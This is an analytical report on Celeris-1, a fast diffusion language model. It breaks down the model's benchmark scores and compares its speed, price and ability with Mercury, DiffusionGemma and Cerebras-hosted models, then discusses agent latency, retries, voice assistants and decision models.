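Opper publishes the results for each test. It lists an index score of 6.3 for Celeris-1 and marks it as belonging to the index's previous version. That score agrees with the 6 that Artificial Analysis published in October. The table combines Opper's scores with the weights in version 4.3.2. Multiplying each test's score by its weight gives the points it adds to the index.

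| Test | What the model has to do | Celeris-1 | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | Write Python code for the next step of a scientific problem | 22% | 10% | 2.2 |
| Long-context reasoning | Answer questions that require reasoning over long texts | 38% | 5% | 1.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions from many fields | 7% | 10% | 0.7 |
| GDP.pdf | Answer professional questions about long documents | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |
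| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete computing tasks by typing commands | 0% | 10% | 0 |
| AutomationBench | Carry out office work across several business apps | 0% | 5% | 0 |
| GDPval | Produce the kinds of files that people in 44 occupations produce | 0% | 10% | 0 |
| AA-Briefcase | Complete linked tasks from office projects that last several weeks | Elo 152 | 15% | 0 |

The points add up to 4.9. Apart from small rounding differences, the other 1.4 must come from the remaining quarter of the index, a physics test and a test of factual knowledge. This close fit is good evidence that Opper's scores are the ones Artificial Analysis used. SciCode and long-context reasoning provide about two thirds of the total, while tests worth 40% of the index add nothing.

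Opper also lists 78% for MMLU-Pro, slightly above Celeris's own 75.9%, but the source of this score is less certain. Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro from its index in January 2026, six months before Celeris-1 came out, and has since stopped actively reporting it. The firm may have continued to run the test. Opper presents all its scores as independent but doesn't name the tester for this one. The score still supports Celeris's claim, but less strongly than one published by Artificial Analysis would.

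A small difference in the prompt could explain the two-point gap. Artificial Analysis asks the model to put its chosen letter on the last line, so even a model without a reasoning mode can work through the question first. If Celeris asked for the letter alone, its score would probably be lower.

MMLU-Pro no longer separates the best models well. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the firm dropped it and two other tests because leading models were scoring close to the maximum, citing 90.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Celeris-1's 78% shows considerable knowledge of academic subjects but gives little evidence of how well it handles harder work.

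GPQA Diamond allows a fairer comparison with other diffusion models than most of the remaining tests, because Artificial Analysis changed how it graded several of those during the summer and fall. Celeris-1 scores 63%, close to DiffusionGemma's 66.9%. Opper's page on *Mercury 2* lists a score of 77% for that model. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

### What the near-zero scores mean

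Celeris-1 fails almost completely on tests where it has to act, but the zeros don't all mean the same thing.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in areas such as software engineering, system administration and security. The model can take up to 500 steps, and it passes a task only if the result passes every check. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, for 198 attempts in total. A single success would give a score of 0.5%, so a rounded score of 0% means Celeris-1 succeeded in none or almost none of the attempts.

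Celeris-1 scored zero on AutomationBench, even though the benchmark gives partial credit. Its 657 tasks take place in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The model has to find and call the right functions in each app within 50 turns. It earns credit for each objective it completes, but gets nothing for a task if it breaks a rule, for example by changing something it should have left alone. The overall score doesn't show whether Celeris-1 failed to complete objectives or completed some and lost the credit by breaking rules.

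The zero on GDPval comes from a relative scale. Judges compare files from two models and choose the better one, and Artificial Analysis turns these choices into Elo ratings. Its index then converts each rating using the formula (Elo − 500)/2000. Any rating of 500 or below counts as zero, so a model can produce usable files and still get no points.

For AA-Briefcase, which uses the same formula, Opper gives the rating itself. Celeris-1 scores 152 on a scale that sets OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning, to 1,000. Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of 848 means the lower-rated model wins about once in 130 comparisons. Artificial Analysis's rating model is more complicated, so this is only a rough guide, but it places Celeris-1 far behind GPT-5.5.

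GDP.pdf shows how strict scoring can hide partial ability. The model gets the text of a long document and answers in a single turn, without tools. The 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria between them, or about 13 each, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. If a model met each criterion 70% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all 13 would be

0.7¹³ ≈ 1%

Celeris-1 also scores 1%. It could therefore get many details right in most answers, which would still be useful to someone who planned to check them. The firm also calculates the average share of criteria each answer meets, and that figure would show whether it does.

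### Possible causes of the weak results

The most obvious explanation for Celeris-1's low index is that the model is small, which would also fit its speed. Small models usually know less and make more mistakes over long tasks. But a small model doesn't have to score this low. Willison noted on August 17 that Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, had an index of 52, within a point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Celeris-1 had an index of 12 earlier that month. Celeris hasn't disclosed the model's size, so it could still be much smaller than 27 billion parameters.

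Celeris-1's lack of a reasoning mode probably matters too. An agent has to plan, notice failed commands and try something else, and writing out intermediate thinking helps with all of this. Celeris-1 can write some explanation in its answers, but Celeris doesn't offer a version trained to reason at length. Mercury 2 does reason, and it scores higher than Celeris-1 on every test that Opper lists under the same name for both models.

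Diffusion itself might also cause errors. A command or a tool call has to be exactly right, and a model that generates several tokens at once can produce parts that don't match, such as the name of one function with the settings of another. Over dozens of turns, even rare mistakes would ruin many tasks. Still, a diffusion model can complete tasks with tools. Mercury 2 scored 27% on Terminal-Bench Hard, an earlier set of command-line tasks, and 71% on a simulated customer service test for a phone company. Those tests differ from the ones used for Celeris-1, so the scores don't measure the gap between the two models.

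Celeris-1 may also have scored zero because it had little training in choosing tool calls well. Developers often train models specifically to use tools, and Celeris added tool calling only after the launch. The feature was available by September 9, before or around the time Artificial Analysis began using the two newer agent tests in its index, so a missing feature is unlikely to explain the zeros.

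These explanations can all be true, and Artificial Analysis's scores can't separate them because Celeris-1 differs from each of the other models in several ways. Celeris could test the effect of diffusion by training an autoregressive model of the same size on the same data and giving both models the same agent tasks. Outside researchers can't run that experiment without the weights, but they could examine the failed attempts. Invalid commands would point to a problem with generating tokens together, while valid commands based on a wrong plan would point to size, training or the lack of reasoning.

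## How Celeris-1 compares with other fast models

Several other language models generate about 1,000 tokens per second. Google and Inception Labs have reached that speed with diffusion models, and OpenAI with an autoregressive model on specialized chips. Google has published much more about its model than Celeris has, so it is easier to see where the Google model's speed comes from.

### DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4

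Google released DiffusionGemma on June 10, 2026, six weeks before Celeris-1 came out. *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) describes it as an experimental model under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone download, modify and sell the model. It has about 26 billion parameters, uses 3.8 billion of them for each token, and generates text in blocks of 256 tokens.

Google reports that DiffusionGemma generates more than 1,000 tokens per second on one H100, a server chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Deutscher (2026), in *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model*, also reports more than 700 tokens per second on the GeForce RTX 5090, a desktop chip. Both figures are for the model running on its own chip, without an internet connection or a queue of other customers' requests. People who run a model on a desktop computer usually send one request at a time, which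 is when diffusion has its greatest advantage.

DiffusionGemma has the same architecture as the autoregressive model Gemma 4 26B A4B, according to Google's developer guide *DiffusionGemma*. The two models are the same size and share most of their training, so any difference in speed on the same chip comes mainly from how they generate text. Neither Celeris nor Inception has published a matched pair like this.

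The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* describes a chart in which Google compares the speed of its models on one H100. DiffusionGemma generates about 1,100 tokens per second, and three Gemma 4 models, with 12, 26 and 31 billion parameters, generate between 190 and 440. The Gemma 4 models use multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which a small addition to the network drafts the next few tokens, so they are a fairer baseline than models using plain autoregressive generation.

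DiffusionGemma is between 2.5 and 5.8 times as fast as the models in the chart. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 is probably the fastest of the three, because it uses only 3.8 billion parameters for each token. If so, DiffusionGemma is about 2.5 times as fast as a model of the same size. Google's headline figure is "up to 4x", and Google DeepMind's *Blazing fast inference* gives 4 to 5 times. These larger figures may come from comparing it with Gemma 4 without drafting.

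Most of the difference in speed comes from how many tokens each model produces per pass. DiffusionGemma averages about 20. If Gemma 4 produces four and DiffusionGemma's passes take twice as long, DiffusionGemma is 2.5 times as fast.

DiffusionGemma is faster than Gemma 4 but less accurate. DataNorth's *Google releases DiffusionGemma 26B-A4B* describes the loss in accuracy as small. In Google's chart, DiffusionGemma averages about 71% on two tests, GPQA Diamond and the programming test LiveCodeBench.

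Some of the lost accuracy may come from converting Gemma 4 rather than from diffusion. A model trained for diffusion from the start might lose less accuracy, or it might do worse because it would start without Gemma 4's knowledge. Google would have to train both kinds of model from scratch on the same data to find out.

Celeris-1 scored 22% on SciCode, a test run by Artificial Analysis. Mercury 2, Inception's diffusion model from February 2026, scored 38% according to Opper, and DiffusionGemma scored 34.3% according to LLMBase, although Artificial Analysis may have graded the models at different times and under slightly different rules. Mercury 2 did better than DiffusionGemma on several Artificial Analysis tests, including IFBench, which tests how precisely a model follows instructions. The same two sites list IFBench scores of 70% for Mercury 2 and 59.5% for DiffusionGemma.

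### Mercury from 2025 to 2026

Inception's first product was Mercury Coder, a diffusion model for writing code. *Text Generation by Diffusion* reported at the time that it came in two versions, Mini and Small. According to the developer site Atoms, Mini generated 1,109 tokens per second on an H100 and Small generated 737. Small, which the names suggest is the larger model, was about a third slower.

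Mercury 2 added reasoning and came second to Celeris-1 in Celeris's own speed test. Its speed as measured by Artificial Analysis then fell from 939 tokens per second on July 24 to 455 on October 25, not counting the wait for the first token. Heavier traffic could explain the drop, since larger batches slow each answer, and Inception said in September that usage had grown more than tenfold since the launch. Inception may also have moved some of its chips to newer models.

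Mercury 2.5 followed on September 8. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* gives its speed as 1,107 tokens per second and says that, to the company's knowledge, it was the largest diffusion language model anyone had trained. Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2.5* showed 770 tokens per second through the API, about 70% of Inception's figure and the second-highest speed among 175 comparable models. The faster model was probably Celeris-1, which is in the same price group and was measured at 1,412 tokens per second earlier that month.

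Inception also says that Mercury 2.5 is 40% more intelligent than Mercury 2. On the Intelligence Index, Mercury 2.5 scores 12 and Mercury 2 scores 11, an increase of only about 9%. The scores are rounded, so the actual increase could be larger, but it is below 20%. Inception's figure probably comes from different tests, on which the two models are further apart.

Mercury 3 came out on October 19. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* gives the following details:

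- It writes 1,068 tokens per second on Nvidia chips.
- Its context window is one million tokens, up from 260,000 for Mercury 2.5.
- Its list price is $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens, the same as Celeris-1's.
- It has more than 40 times as many parameters as Mercury 1, the 2025 model.

Inception charges 10% of the model's input price for cached tokens. With the mix of tokens that Artificial Analysis uses for its blended price, the list price is $0.12 per million tokens, again the same as for Celeris-1. Inception launched the model at half that price.

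### How good Mercury 3 is

Inception says that Mercury 3 beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, two small models built for low cost and speed, while running four to eight times as fast. Mercury 3 runs at 1,068 tokens per second, which would put the two rivals at roughly 130 to 270. Constantin (2026) reports in *Inception says its Mercury 3 model beats GPT-6 Luna* that GLM-5.3 Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also did worse than Mercury 3 in Inception's tests.

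The scores below are from *Results* by ARC Prize, an independent foundation that tests reasoning. In its ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a model must work out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |
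| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 91.0% | 65.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (July 2026) | 90.7% | 59.6% | – |

Mercury 3 and Claude Haiku 5.5 score almost the same on the puzzles. GLM-5.3-Flash does better than Mercury 3 on both sets, so Inception's ranking doesn't hold on every test. In the games, Mercury 3 scores almost nothing and Haiku does only slightly better, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 100%. ARC Prize gives a single set of scores for the whole GPT-6 family, so the closest available comparison with GPT-6 Luna is its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, which scores about the same as Mercury 3.

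These results put Mercury 3 among the good small models of late 2026, well below the best models, but they are still a large advance for diffusion models. Celeris-1 has no reasoning mode and has not shown comparable ability on difficult tasks.

### Does Mercury show that diffusion scales?

Inception concludes from Mercury 3 that the scaling laws for autoregressive models also hold for diffusion models. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how much a model improves with more parameters, data and computation. To find one, researchers train a series of models that differ only in scale.

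The Mercury models don't form such a series. Inception added reasoning between the first version and Mercury 3, used customer feedback to focus the training of Mercury 2.5, and had almost two years to improve its data and methods. Inception reports that scores on standard benchmarks tripled from Mercury 1 Mini to Mercury 3, but some of that gain would probably have come without a larger network.

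Inception's Mercury diffusion models have kept up with small autoregressive models. Microsoft's model catalog compares the first Mercury with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Inception compared Mercury 2.5 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and Mercury 3 scores about the same as Claude Haiku 5.5 on ARC Prize's puzzles. If diffusion stopped working well beyond a few billion parameters, Inception would probably have fallen behind over that period. Nobody has yet shown that diffusion works as well at the size of the largest autoregressive models.

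Mercury 3's speed is harder to explain. If reading parameters from memory takes up most of each pass, a network with 40 times as many parameters should take about 40 times as long per pass. But Mercury 3 is only 4% slower than Mercury Coder Mini, so Inception must have changed something else.

Better hardware could account for much of this. Inception quoted the first Mercury's speed on the H100, which reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, and Mercury 2's on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. One of those, the B200, reads about 8 terabytes per second, or 2.4 times as much. A company can also split a network across several chips, so that each reads only part of it, and it can store each parameter in four bits instead of eight. With eight chips, the largest possible gain is

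2.4 × 8 × 2 ≈ 38

This nearly offsets a 40-fold increase in size, even with no improvement in diffusion. The real gain would be smaller, because the chips have to exchange results during each pass. The example also assumes that the first Mercury ran on one chip at eight bits per parameter.

A mixture-of-experts design could also help, because the 40-fold increase refers to total parameters and such a model uses only some of them for each token. This would greatly reduce the arithmetic in Mercury 3. But it saves less memory reading in a diffusion model, because the tokens in a block use different experts, so Mercury 3 might still have to read most of its parameters.

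Fixing more tokens per pass would avoid that problem. Google's final stage of training nearly quadrupled the number of tokens DiffusionGemma fixes per pass, and a similar improvement in Mercury could offset a fourfold increase in the time per pass. Software improvements also contributed. *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* (Hiner, 2026) reports that Inception used groups of Mercury 3 agents to tune the model, which made it 16% faster.

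Using eight chips for work that one chip used to do would normally raise the cost per token. But Mercury 2 costs $0.25 per million input tokens and $0.75 per million output tokens, slightly more than the much newer Mercury 3. Inception probably also either reduced the computation per token or accepted a lower profit.

Inception has not disclosed Mercury 3's parameter count. Hiner suspects that it is small and that the company wants to avoid comparisons with much larger models. If Mercury 1 had 2 billion parameters, for example, Mercury 3 would have more than 80 billion, far below the trillion or so in some autoregressive models. To show how speed changes with size, Inception would need to publish the number of active parameters, tokens per pass, batch size and number of chips for each version.

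### Autoregressive models on specialized chips

Another way to make a model faster is to speed up each pass. Cerebras, an American chip company, makes a chip about 57 times the size of an H100, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. The chip stores a network's parameters next to the circuits that use them, which avoids most of the slow memory reads, so even an autoregressive model that writes one token per pass can be very fast.

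OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, released on February 12, 2026, runs on these chips. OpenAI gives its output speed as 1,000 tokens per second. Willison (2026), in *13 posts tagged "cerebras"*, notes that Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, with a 128,000-token context window and no image input at launch. Its speed therefore comes partly from the chip and partly from the smaller network. When Willison asked both models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, Spark finished much sooner, but its drawing was clearly worse.

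Kimi K2.6, a newer and much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, belongs to a family of models with about a trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis measured it at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, close to the speed that Inception reports for Mercury 3. Specialized chips can therefore make a very large autoregressive model generate text about as fast as a diffusion model.

Such speed needs a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes, which would fill 23 Cerebras chips before the system stored any data for a customer's request. An 8-billion-parameter model would easily fit on one chip. A company that builds a small diffusion model can get similar speeds from ordinary Nvidia chips, which are easier to buy or rent.

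Mercury's growth at constant speed is weak evidence for diffusion, also because Cerebras's service moved to a much larger model that ran about as fast without diffusion. In August 2024, the service ran Llama 3.1 8B at 1,800 tokens per second, according to Willison. A year later, Cerebras said it could run Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, an autoregressive model, at 2,000. Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters, 60 times as many as the Llama model, and uses 35 billion of them for each token.

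Willison's posts contain another example of how much the serving system affects speed. Cerebras ran Llama 3.1 70B at 450 tokens per second in August 2024 and at 2,000 two months later. The model was the same, so the gain must have come from better software, more chips per request or both.

Diffusion and specialized chips could be combined, but their speedups would not simply multiply, because diffusion can save less time on a chip that already spends little time waiting for memory.

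### Speed, ability and price compared

The table uses version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, the latest version on which both Celeris-1 and Mercury have scores. Artificial Analysis took its speed measurements in late October 2026 and excluded the wait for the first token. The companies' own speed figures probably exclude it too. The index scores are all from Artificial Analysis, and the other details come from its listings or the developers.

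| Model | Output speed, tokens per second | Who measured the speed | Index 4.3.2 | Context window | List price per million tokens, input / output | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celeris-1 | 1,521 | Artificial Analysis | 6 | 131K | $0.20 / $0.70 | Closed |
| Mercury 2 | 455 | Artificial Analysis | 11 | 128K | $0.25 / $0.75 | Closed |
| Mercury 2.5 | 728 | Artificial Analysis | 12 | 260K | $0.20 / $0.75 | Closed |
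| Mercury 3 | 1,068 | Inception | – | 1M | $0.20 / $0.70 | Closed |
| DiffusionGemma | Over 1,000 | Google, on one H100 | – | 256K | Free to download | Open |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,000 | OpenAI | – | 128K | Not announced at launch | Closed |

The dashes leave out scores from other versions of the index.

Companies tend to report higher speeds than customers see. Artificial Analysis measured Mercury 2.5 at 66% to 70% of the speed Inception reported. If the same ratio held for Mercury 3, it would generate about 700 to 750 tokens per second through the API, roughly half of Celeris-1's speed. Even at Inception's figure of 1,068 tokens per second, Mercury 3 would be about 30% slower than Celeris-1.

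The Mercury models reason before they answer, so they trail Celeris-1 by more in response time than in output speed. In late October, Artificial Analysis calculated the time to return a 500-token answer, including the wait and any reasoning. It was 0.89 seconds for Celeris-1, 4.26 for Mercury 2.5 and 8.92 for Mercury 2. Mercury 2.5 had about half the output speed of Celeris-1 but took almost five times as long to respond. Inception lets customers shorten the wait by reducing how much Mercury 2.5 reasons, though this probably makes it less accurate.

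### Celeris-1's position at launch and now

Celeris-1 was probably the fastest widely available diffusion model when it came out. Early August reports put its speed at more than twice what Artificial Analysis had measured for Mercury 2 in late July. But Celeris-1 most likely cost eight times as much as Mercury 2 at first, and its context window was only about a sixteenth as large, which limited it to fairly short texts.

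By the end of November, Celeris had removed most of those disadvantages and was still ahead on speed. Artificial Analysis measured Celeris-1 at 720 tokens per second with the wait included, more than twice the speed of Mercury 2. Celeris-1 also starts answering sooner. In early December it took 0.68 seconds to start, compared with 2.09 seconds for Mercury 2.5. Artificial Analysis's figure for Mercury 2.5 includes the time spent reasoning.

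Mercury 3 is now the most serious competitor. It has the same list price as Celeris-1, a context window almost eight times as large, and much stronger evidence of reasoning ability. Customers can also get it through several providers, including OpenRouter and Baseten, while Celeris is the only provider of its own model. Artificial Analysis had not listed Mercury 3 by early December, so there was no outside measurement of its speed to compare with Celeris-1's.

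Mercury 3 and Celeris-1 have the same list price per token, but a reasoning model often uses more tokens. Suppose Mercury 3 writes 500 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer, while Celeris-1 writes only the answer. At the speeds in the table, Mercury 3 takes 0.75 seconds to write its output and Celeris-1 takes 0.20. Mercury 3's output also costs 2.7 times as much at list price, or 1.3 times as much with the launch discount. Celeris-1 is therefore faster and cheaper for requests it can answer correctly without reasoning.

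## Where fast responses matter in practice

An adult reads about 240 words a minute, or just over 5 tokens per second, so someone who reads an answer as it appears gains little from output speeds of thousands of tokens per second. Software gains more because it can act on an answer immediately.

### Delay across chains of calls

A software agent adds the result of each tool call to its prompt before it calls the model again, so the delays add up. Celeris reports a median response time of 158 milliseconds. At that speed, ten model calls take about 1.6 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for a model that takes two seconds per call.

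An agent's calls to Celeris-1 will often take longer than 158 milliseconds, because the prompt grows with every step. At the end of November, Artificial Analysis measured an average wait of 0.73 seconds for the first answer token. Ten calls would then take 7.3 seconds plus the time to write the answers, making the chain less than three times as fast as the 20-second one. That average includes prompts of 100,000 tokens, so an agent with short prompts should have shorter waits.

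Tools also take time. If a step spends 1.2 seconds on the model and 0.8 on a tool, cutting the model's part to 0.158 seconds reduces the step from 2 seconds to 0.96. The model is 7.6 times as fast, but the step is only about twice as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Here f is the share of the step's time that the model originally took (0.6) and s is how many times faster the model has become (7.6), so the whole step becomes 2.1 times as fast. Even a model that answered instantly would make the step only 2.5 times as fast. Once the model takes 0.158 seconds, the developer can save more time by improving the tool than by speeding up the model further.

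Speed matters less when the calls don't depend on each other. An agent summarizing ten documents can send all ten requests at once and get the slower model's answers in about two seconds. The faster model then saves less than two seconds, compared with 18 in the chain.

Long chains are also more likely to include an unusually slow call, which a median doesn't show. If one call in 20 takes two seconds and the rest take 0.158 seconds, about 40% of ten-call chains contain at least one slow call. The average chain then takes 2.5 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds if every call took 0.158.

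### The cost of retries

A fast model can lose its advantage if it makes more mistakes. The example below keeps the step times of 0.96 and 2 seconds and assumes that the fast model gets 80% of steps right and the slower one 95%.

| | Fast model | Slower model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per step if the agent notices each error and retries at once | 1.2 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| Chance that ten steps in a row are right | 11% | 60% |
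| Average time for ten steps if the agent notices errors only at the end and starts again | 89 seconds | 33 seconds |

The fast model keeps most of its speed advantage if each step is checked immediately. If errors are found only at the end, it takes almost three times as long as the slower model. It would have to get about 88% of steps right to match the slower model's time.

The example treats every attempt as independent, but a model often repeats its mistake when it gets the same prompt again. It can therefore be better to send a failed step to a different model. If Celeris-1 answered in 0.158 seconds and a two-second model handled the 20% of answers that failed a check, the average would be

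0.158 + 0.2 × 2 ≈ 0.56 seconds

Celeris-1 scored close to zero on Artificial Analysis's agent tests, so it is a poor choice for running a whole task. It makes more sense for small, easily checked steps in a task that a stronger model directs, and only if the checks catch its errors.

### The uses Celeris recommends

Celeris recommends its model for choosing a tool, extracting fields from text, scoring, and rewriting search queries. All four tasks have short outputs that a program can at least partly check.

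A shop might receive the message "Order 48213 came on Tuesday with a cracked lid. Can you send another one to my office?" The shop's software sends the message to Celeris-1 with instructions to return four fields in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The instructions list the permitted values and require "null" for anything the message doesn't mention. The table shows a correct reply and how the software can check it.

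| Field | Value | Check |
|---|---|---|
| order_number | 48213 | The number appears in the message and belongs to this customer |
| problem | damaged | The value is on the permitted list |
| request | replacement | The value is on the permitted list, and the order is recent enough to qualify |
| address | office | The customer's account has a saved address with this label |

Before these checks, the software confirms that the reply is valid JSON with exactly four fields. If anything fails, it can try another model or pass the message to an employee. The checks can't catch a wrong value that is still on the list, such as "refund" instead of "replacement", so someone should also read a sample of the results.

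A thousand requests with 300 input tokens and 40 output tokens each cost about nine cents at Celeris's list price. Artificial Analysis measured the model's output speed at 1,521 tokens per second in late October, excluding the wait before output begins. At that speed, the model writes a 40-token reply in 26 milliseconds, so almost all of the response time goes to the network, any queue and reading the prompt.

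The request also suits parallel decoding, because the message determines nearly every field.

The other three uses need different checks:

- **Choosing a tool.** The software can confirm that the tool exists and that its settings have the right form. For actions that are hard to undo, such as issuing a refund, it should also check the customer's eligibility in its own records.
- **Scoring.** A search service might ask the model to rate each result from 1 to 5. The developer can compare a few hundred ratings with those of human reviewers before relying on the rest.
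- **Rewriting queries.** A shopper looking at a rain jacket might ask, "Does the blue one come in large?" The model turns this into "blue rain jacket size large", which a search engine can use without the earlier conversation. The service can search for both versions and combine the results, so a bad rewrite does less harm.

Celeris advises customers to use another model for very long answers, even though Celeris-1 could save the most time on them. A 5,000-token answer takes about four seconds at 1,500 tokens per second, including a typical wait, but more than a minute at the 69 tokens per second that Celeris's test implies for GPT-5. Celeris therefore probably gives this advice because of quality or a limit on output length. A model has more opportunities to contradict itself in a long report, which is also much harder to check than an answer with four fields.

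### Voice

People in conversation typically leave only about 0.2 seconds between turns. Before a voice assistant can answer, it has to detect that the caller has stopped speaking, finish transcribing, get a reply from a language model and turn it into audio.

Suppose everything except the language model takes 0.65 seconds, including 0.3 seconds to check that the caller has finished and not just paused. The caller then waits 0.81 seconds if the model takes 0.16 seconds, and 1.65 seconds if it takes one second, which is long enough to wonder whether the line is still open. The faster model cuts the wait by about half, but even an instant model would leave it at 0.65 seconds, still above 0.2 seconds.

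Output speed matters less for voice assistants than for agents. Speech at 150 words a minute uses only about 3 tokens per second, and the assistant can start talking as soon as it has the first sentence. An autoregressive model that writes 100 tokens per second finishes a 20-token sentence in 0.2 seconds. Writing the same sentence at 1,500 tokens per second saves about 0.19 seconds, so the wait for the first token often matters more.

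Generating text in blocks can even be a disadvantage here, because the model may have to finish a block before the server can send the first word. At 1,000 tokens per second, Google's DiffusionGemma needs about a quarter of a second for a 256-token block, which is longer than the 100-token-per-second model takes to write its first sentence. Smaller blocks would reduce this delay, but Celeris hasn't disclosed whether its model uses blocks or how large they are.

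The language model's speed has a greater effect on the pause before a reply when a question requires a lookup. To answer "Where is my package?", an assistant may call the model once to choose a tool and again to phrase the result. If each call takes one second and the lookup takes half a second, together they add 2.5 seconds to the pause. Cutting each call to 0.16 seconds reduces that total to 0.82 seconds.

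### Reports from users

No named customer or independent developer appears to have published results from using Celeris-1 in a product. The best outside evidence on its reliability is the error rate reported by Artificial Analysis, which was 1.9% in early December. If calls failed independently at that rate, about 17% of ten-call chains would contain at least one failure. But failures often cluster during an outage, when an immediate retry is unlikely to help.

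Celeris is the model's only provider, so customers can't get it elsewhere during an outage. Opper doesn't currently offer it through its gateway. A developer who needs a backup has to choose a different model and test the same prompts on it.

More companies have used Inception's Mercury diffusion models, but most public information about their use comes from Inception. In September, Inception reported that thousands of developers had built with Mercury 2 and that dozens of large organizations used it in live products for search, voice and coding. The next month, it listed voice and chat support, real-time tutoring, data engineering and web navigation among the early uses of Mercury 3.

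These reports suggest that customers want fast diffusion models for the kinds of work Celeris recommends. They are weaker evidence for Celeris-1 itself, because the Mercury models can reason before they answer and some of these uses may depend on that.

A company can learn more from testing a model on its own past work. *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)* (Zinner, 2026) describes such a trial at the newsletter Future Shock. The newsletter's software already sorted incoming stories and recorded the results, so the team could run a sample of past stories through five models and compare their choices with those records. The same method would work for Celeris-1, although all five models in the trial were of a newer kind that doesn't write text.

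### Decision models

A decision model returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Gosthipaty and Lysandre (2026), in *Decision Models in Hugging Face*, give the example of a customer who writes that a company has charged them twice and asks for a refund that day. The company needs to know which team should handle the message, how urgent it is and whether the customer wants a refund. Each question has a short list of possible answers, so the model doesn't need to write anything.

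The startup TypeSafe popularized this kind of model in September 2026 with Jev. TypeSafe calls it a "System One" model, after the psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking, but Willison and most others prefer "decision model".

The usual method takes a single pass. The network reads the text and the question and calculates a score z for each permitted answer. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

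p(answer i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

A softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and −1 for the billing, technical and sales teams into probabilities of about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. An autoregressive model also needs only one pass to produce these scores, so diffusion loses its main advantage here.

Parikh (2026), in *To Make, or to Buy*, explains that Jev gives three types of answer. A "choice" is a set of probabilities for the options on a list. A "noul" is the probability that a statement is true. A "score" is a weighted average over ordered levels. In Parikh's example, Jev rates how enthusiastic a restaurant reviewer is about some curly fries, where "lukewarm" counts as 0, "happy" as 1 and "thrilled" as 2. It gives the levels probabilities of 0%, 51% and 49%, so the score is

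0 × 0 + 1 × 0.51 + 2 × 0.49 = 1.49

Jev returned 1.48, and the difference is probably due to rounding. The probabilities contain information that the average leaves out. A reviewer who was equally likely to be lukewarm or thrilled would get a score of 1, the same as one who was certainly happy.

Parikh also estimates the cost of answering 400,000 such questions, assuming 250 input tokens per question and 50 output tokens if the model writes its answer. Jev would cost $4.20, and GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, would cost $13. The same tokens would cost $34 at Celeris-1's list price.

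Other companies quickly released their own decision models. OpenAI offers a Decisions API based on GPT-6 Luna, and Perplexity, Liquid and Cloudflare also have models. Technopolis News' *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (2026) reports that every hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as Google, Amazon or Microsoft) soon had one, and that an Amazon engineer built one in a weekend. gen-ai.news' *What is Decision 3.0?* (2026) describes a family of five open models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, that can also answer questions about images.

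Microsoft released the first version of its decision model, Microsoft-Decision-1, in October. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) lists the model's intended uses as routing, classification, prioritization, verification and workflow control. Microsoft has since made it available as a judge of other models' work. *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* (Kim and Qardahji, 2026) explains that the model suits questions with short, fixed answers, such as whether an agent followed a policy. Celeris recommends Celeris-1 for this same scoring job.

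Use of decision models grew quickly. In October, they received more than a quarter of requests through the software company Vercel's model router, according to Technopolis News. In one week in November, TypeSafe's models handled more than 1.5 billion queries on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Because each decision costs so little, request counts make the category look larger than revenue would. At about four cents per thousand decisions, 1.5 billion queries would bring in only $60,000.

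### How reliable the probabilities are

The probability helps a company decide when to pay for a better answer. Parikh formalizes this decision with Chow's reject rule, which compares the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of asking someone else. If sending a message to the wrong team costs $1 and having an employee read it costs 10 cents, the software should accept the model's answer when its probability is above 90% and ask the employee otherwise.

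The rule works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it assigns a 90% probability are correct. If only 70% of them are correct, the company loses an average of 30 cents on each one it accepts, three times the cost of asking.

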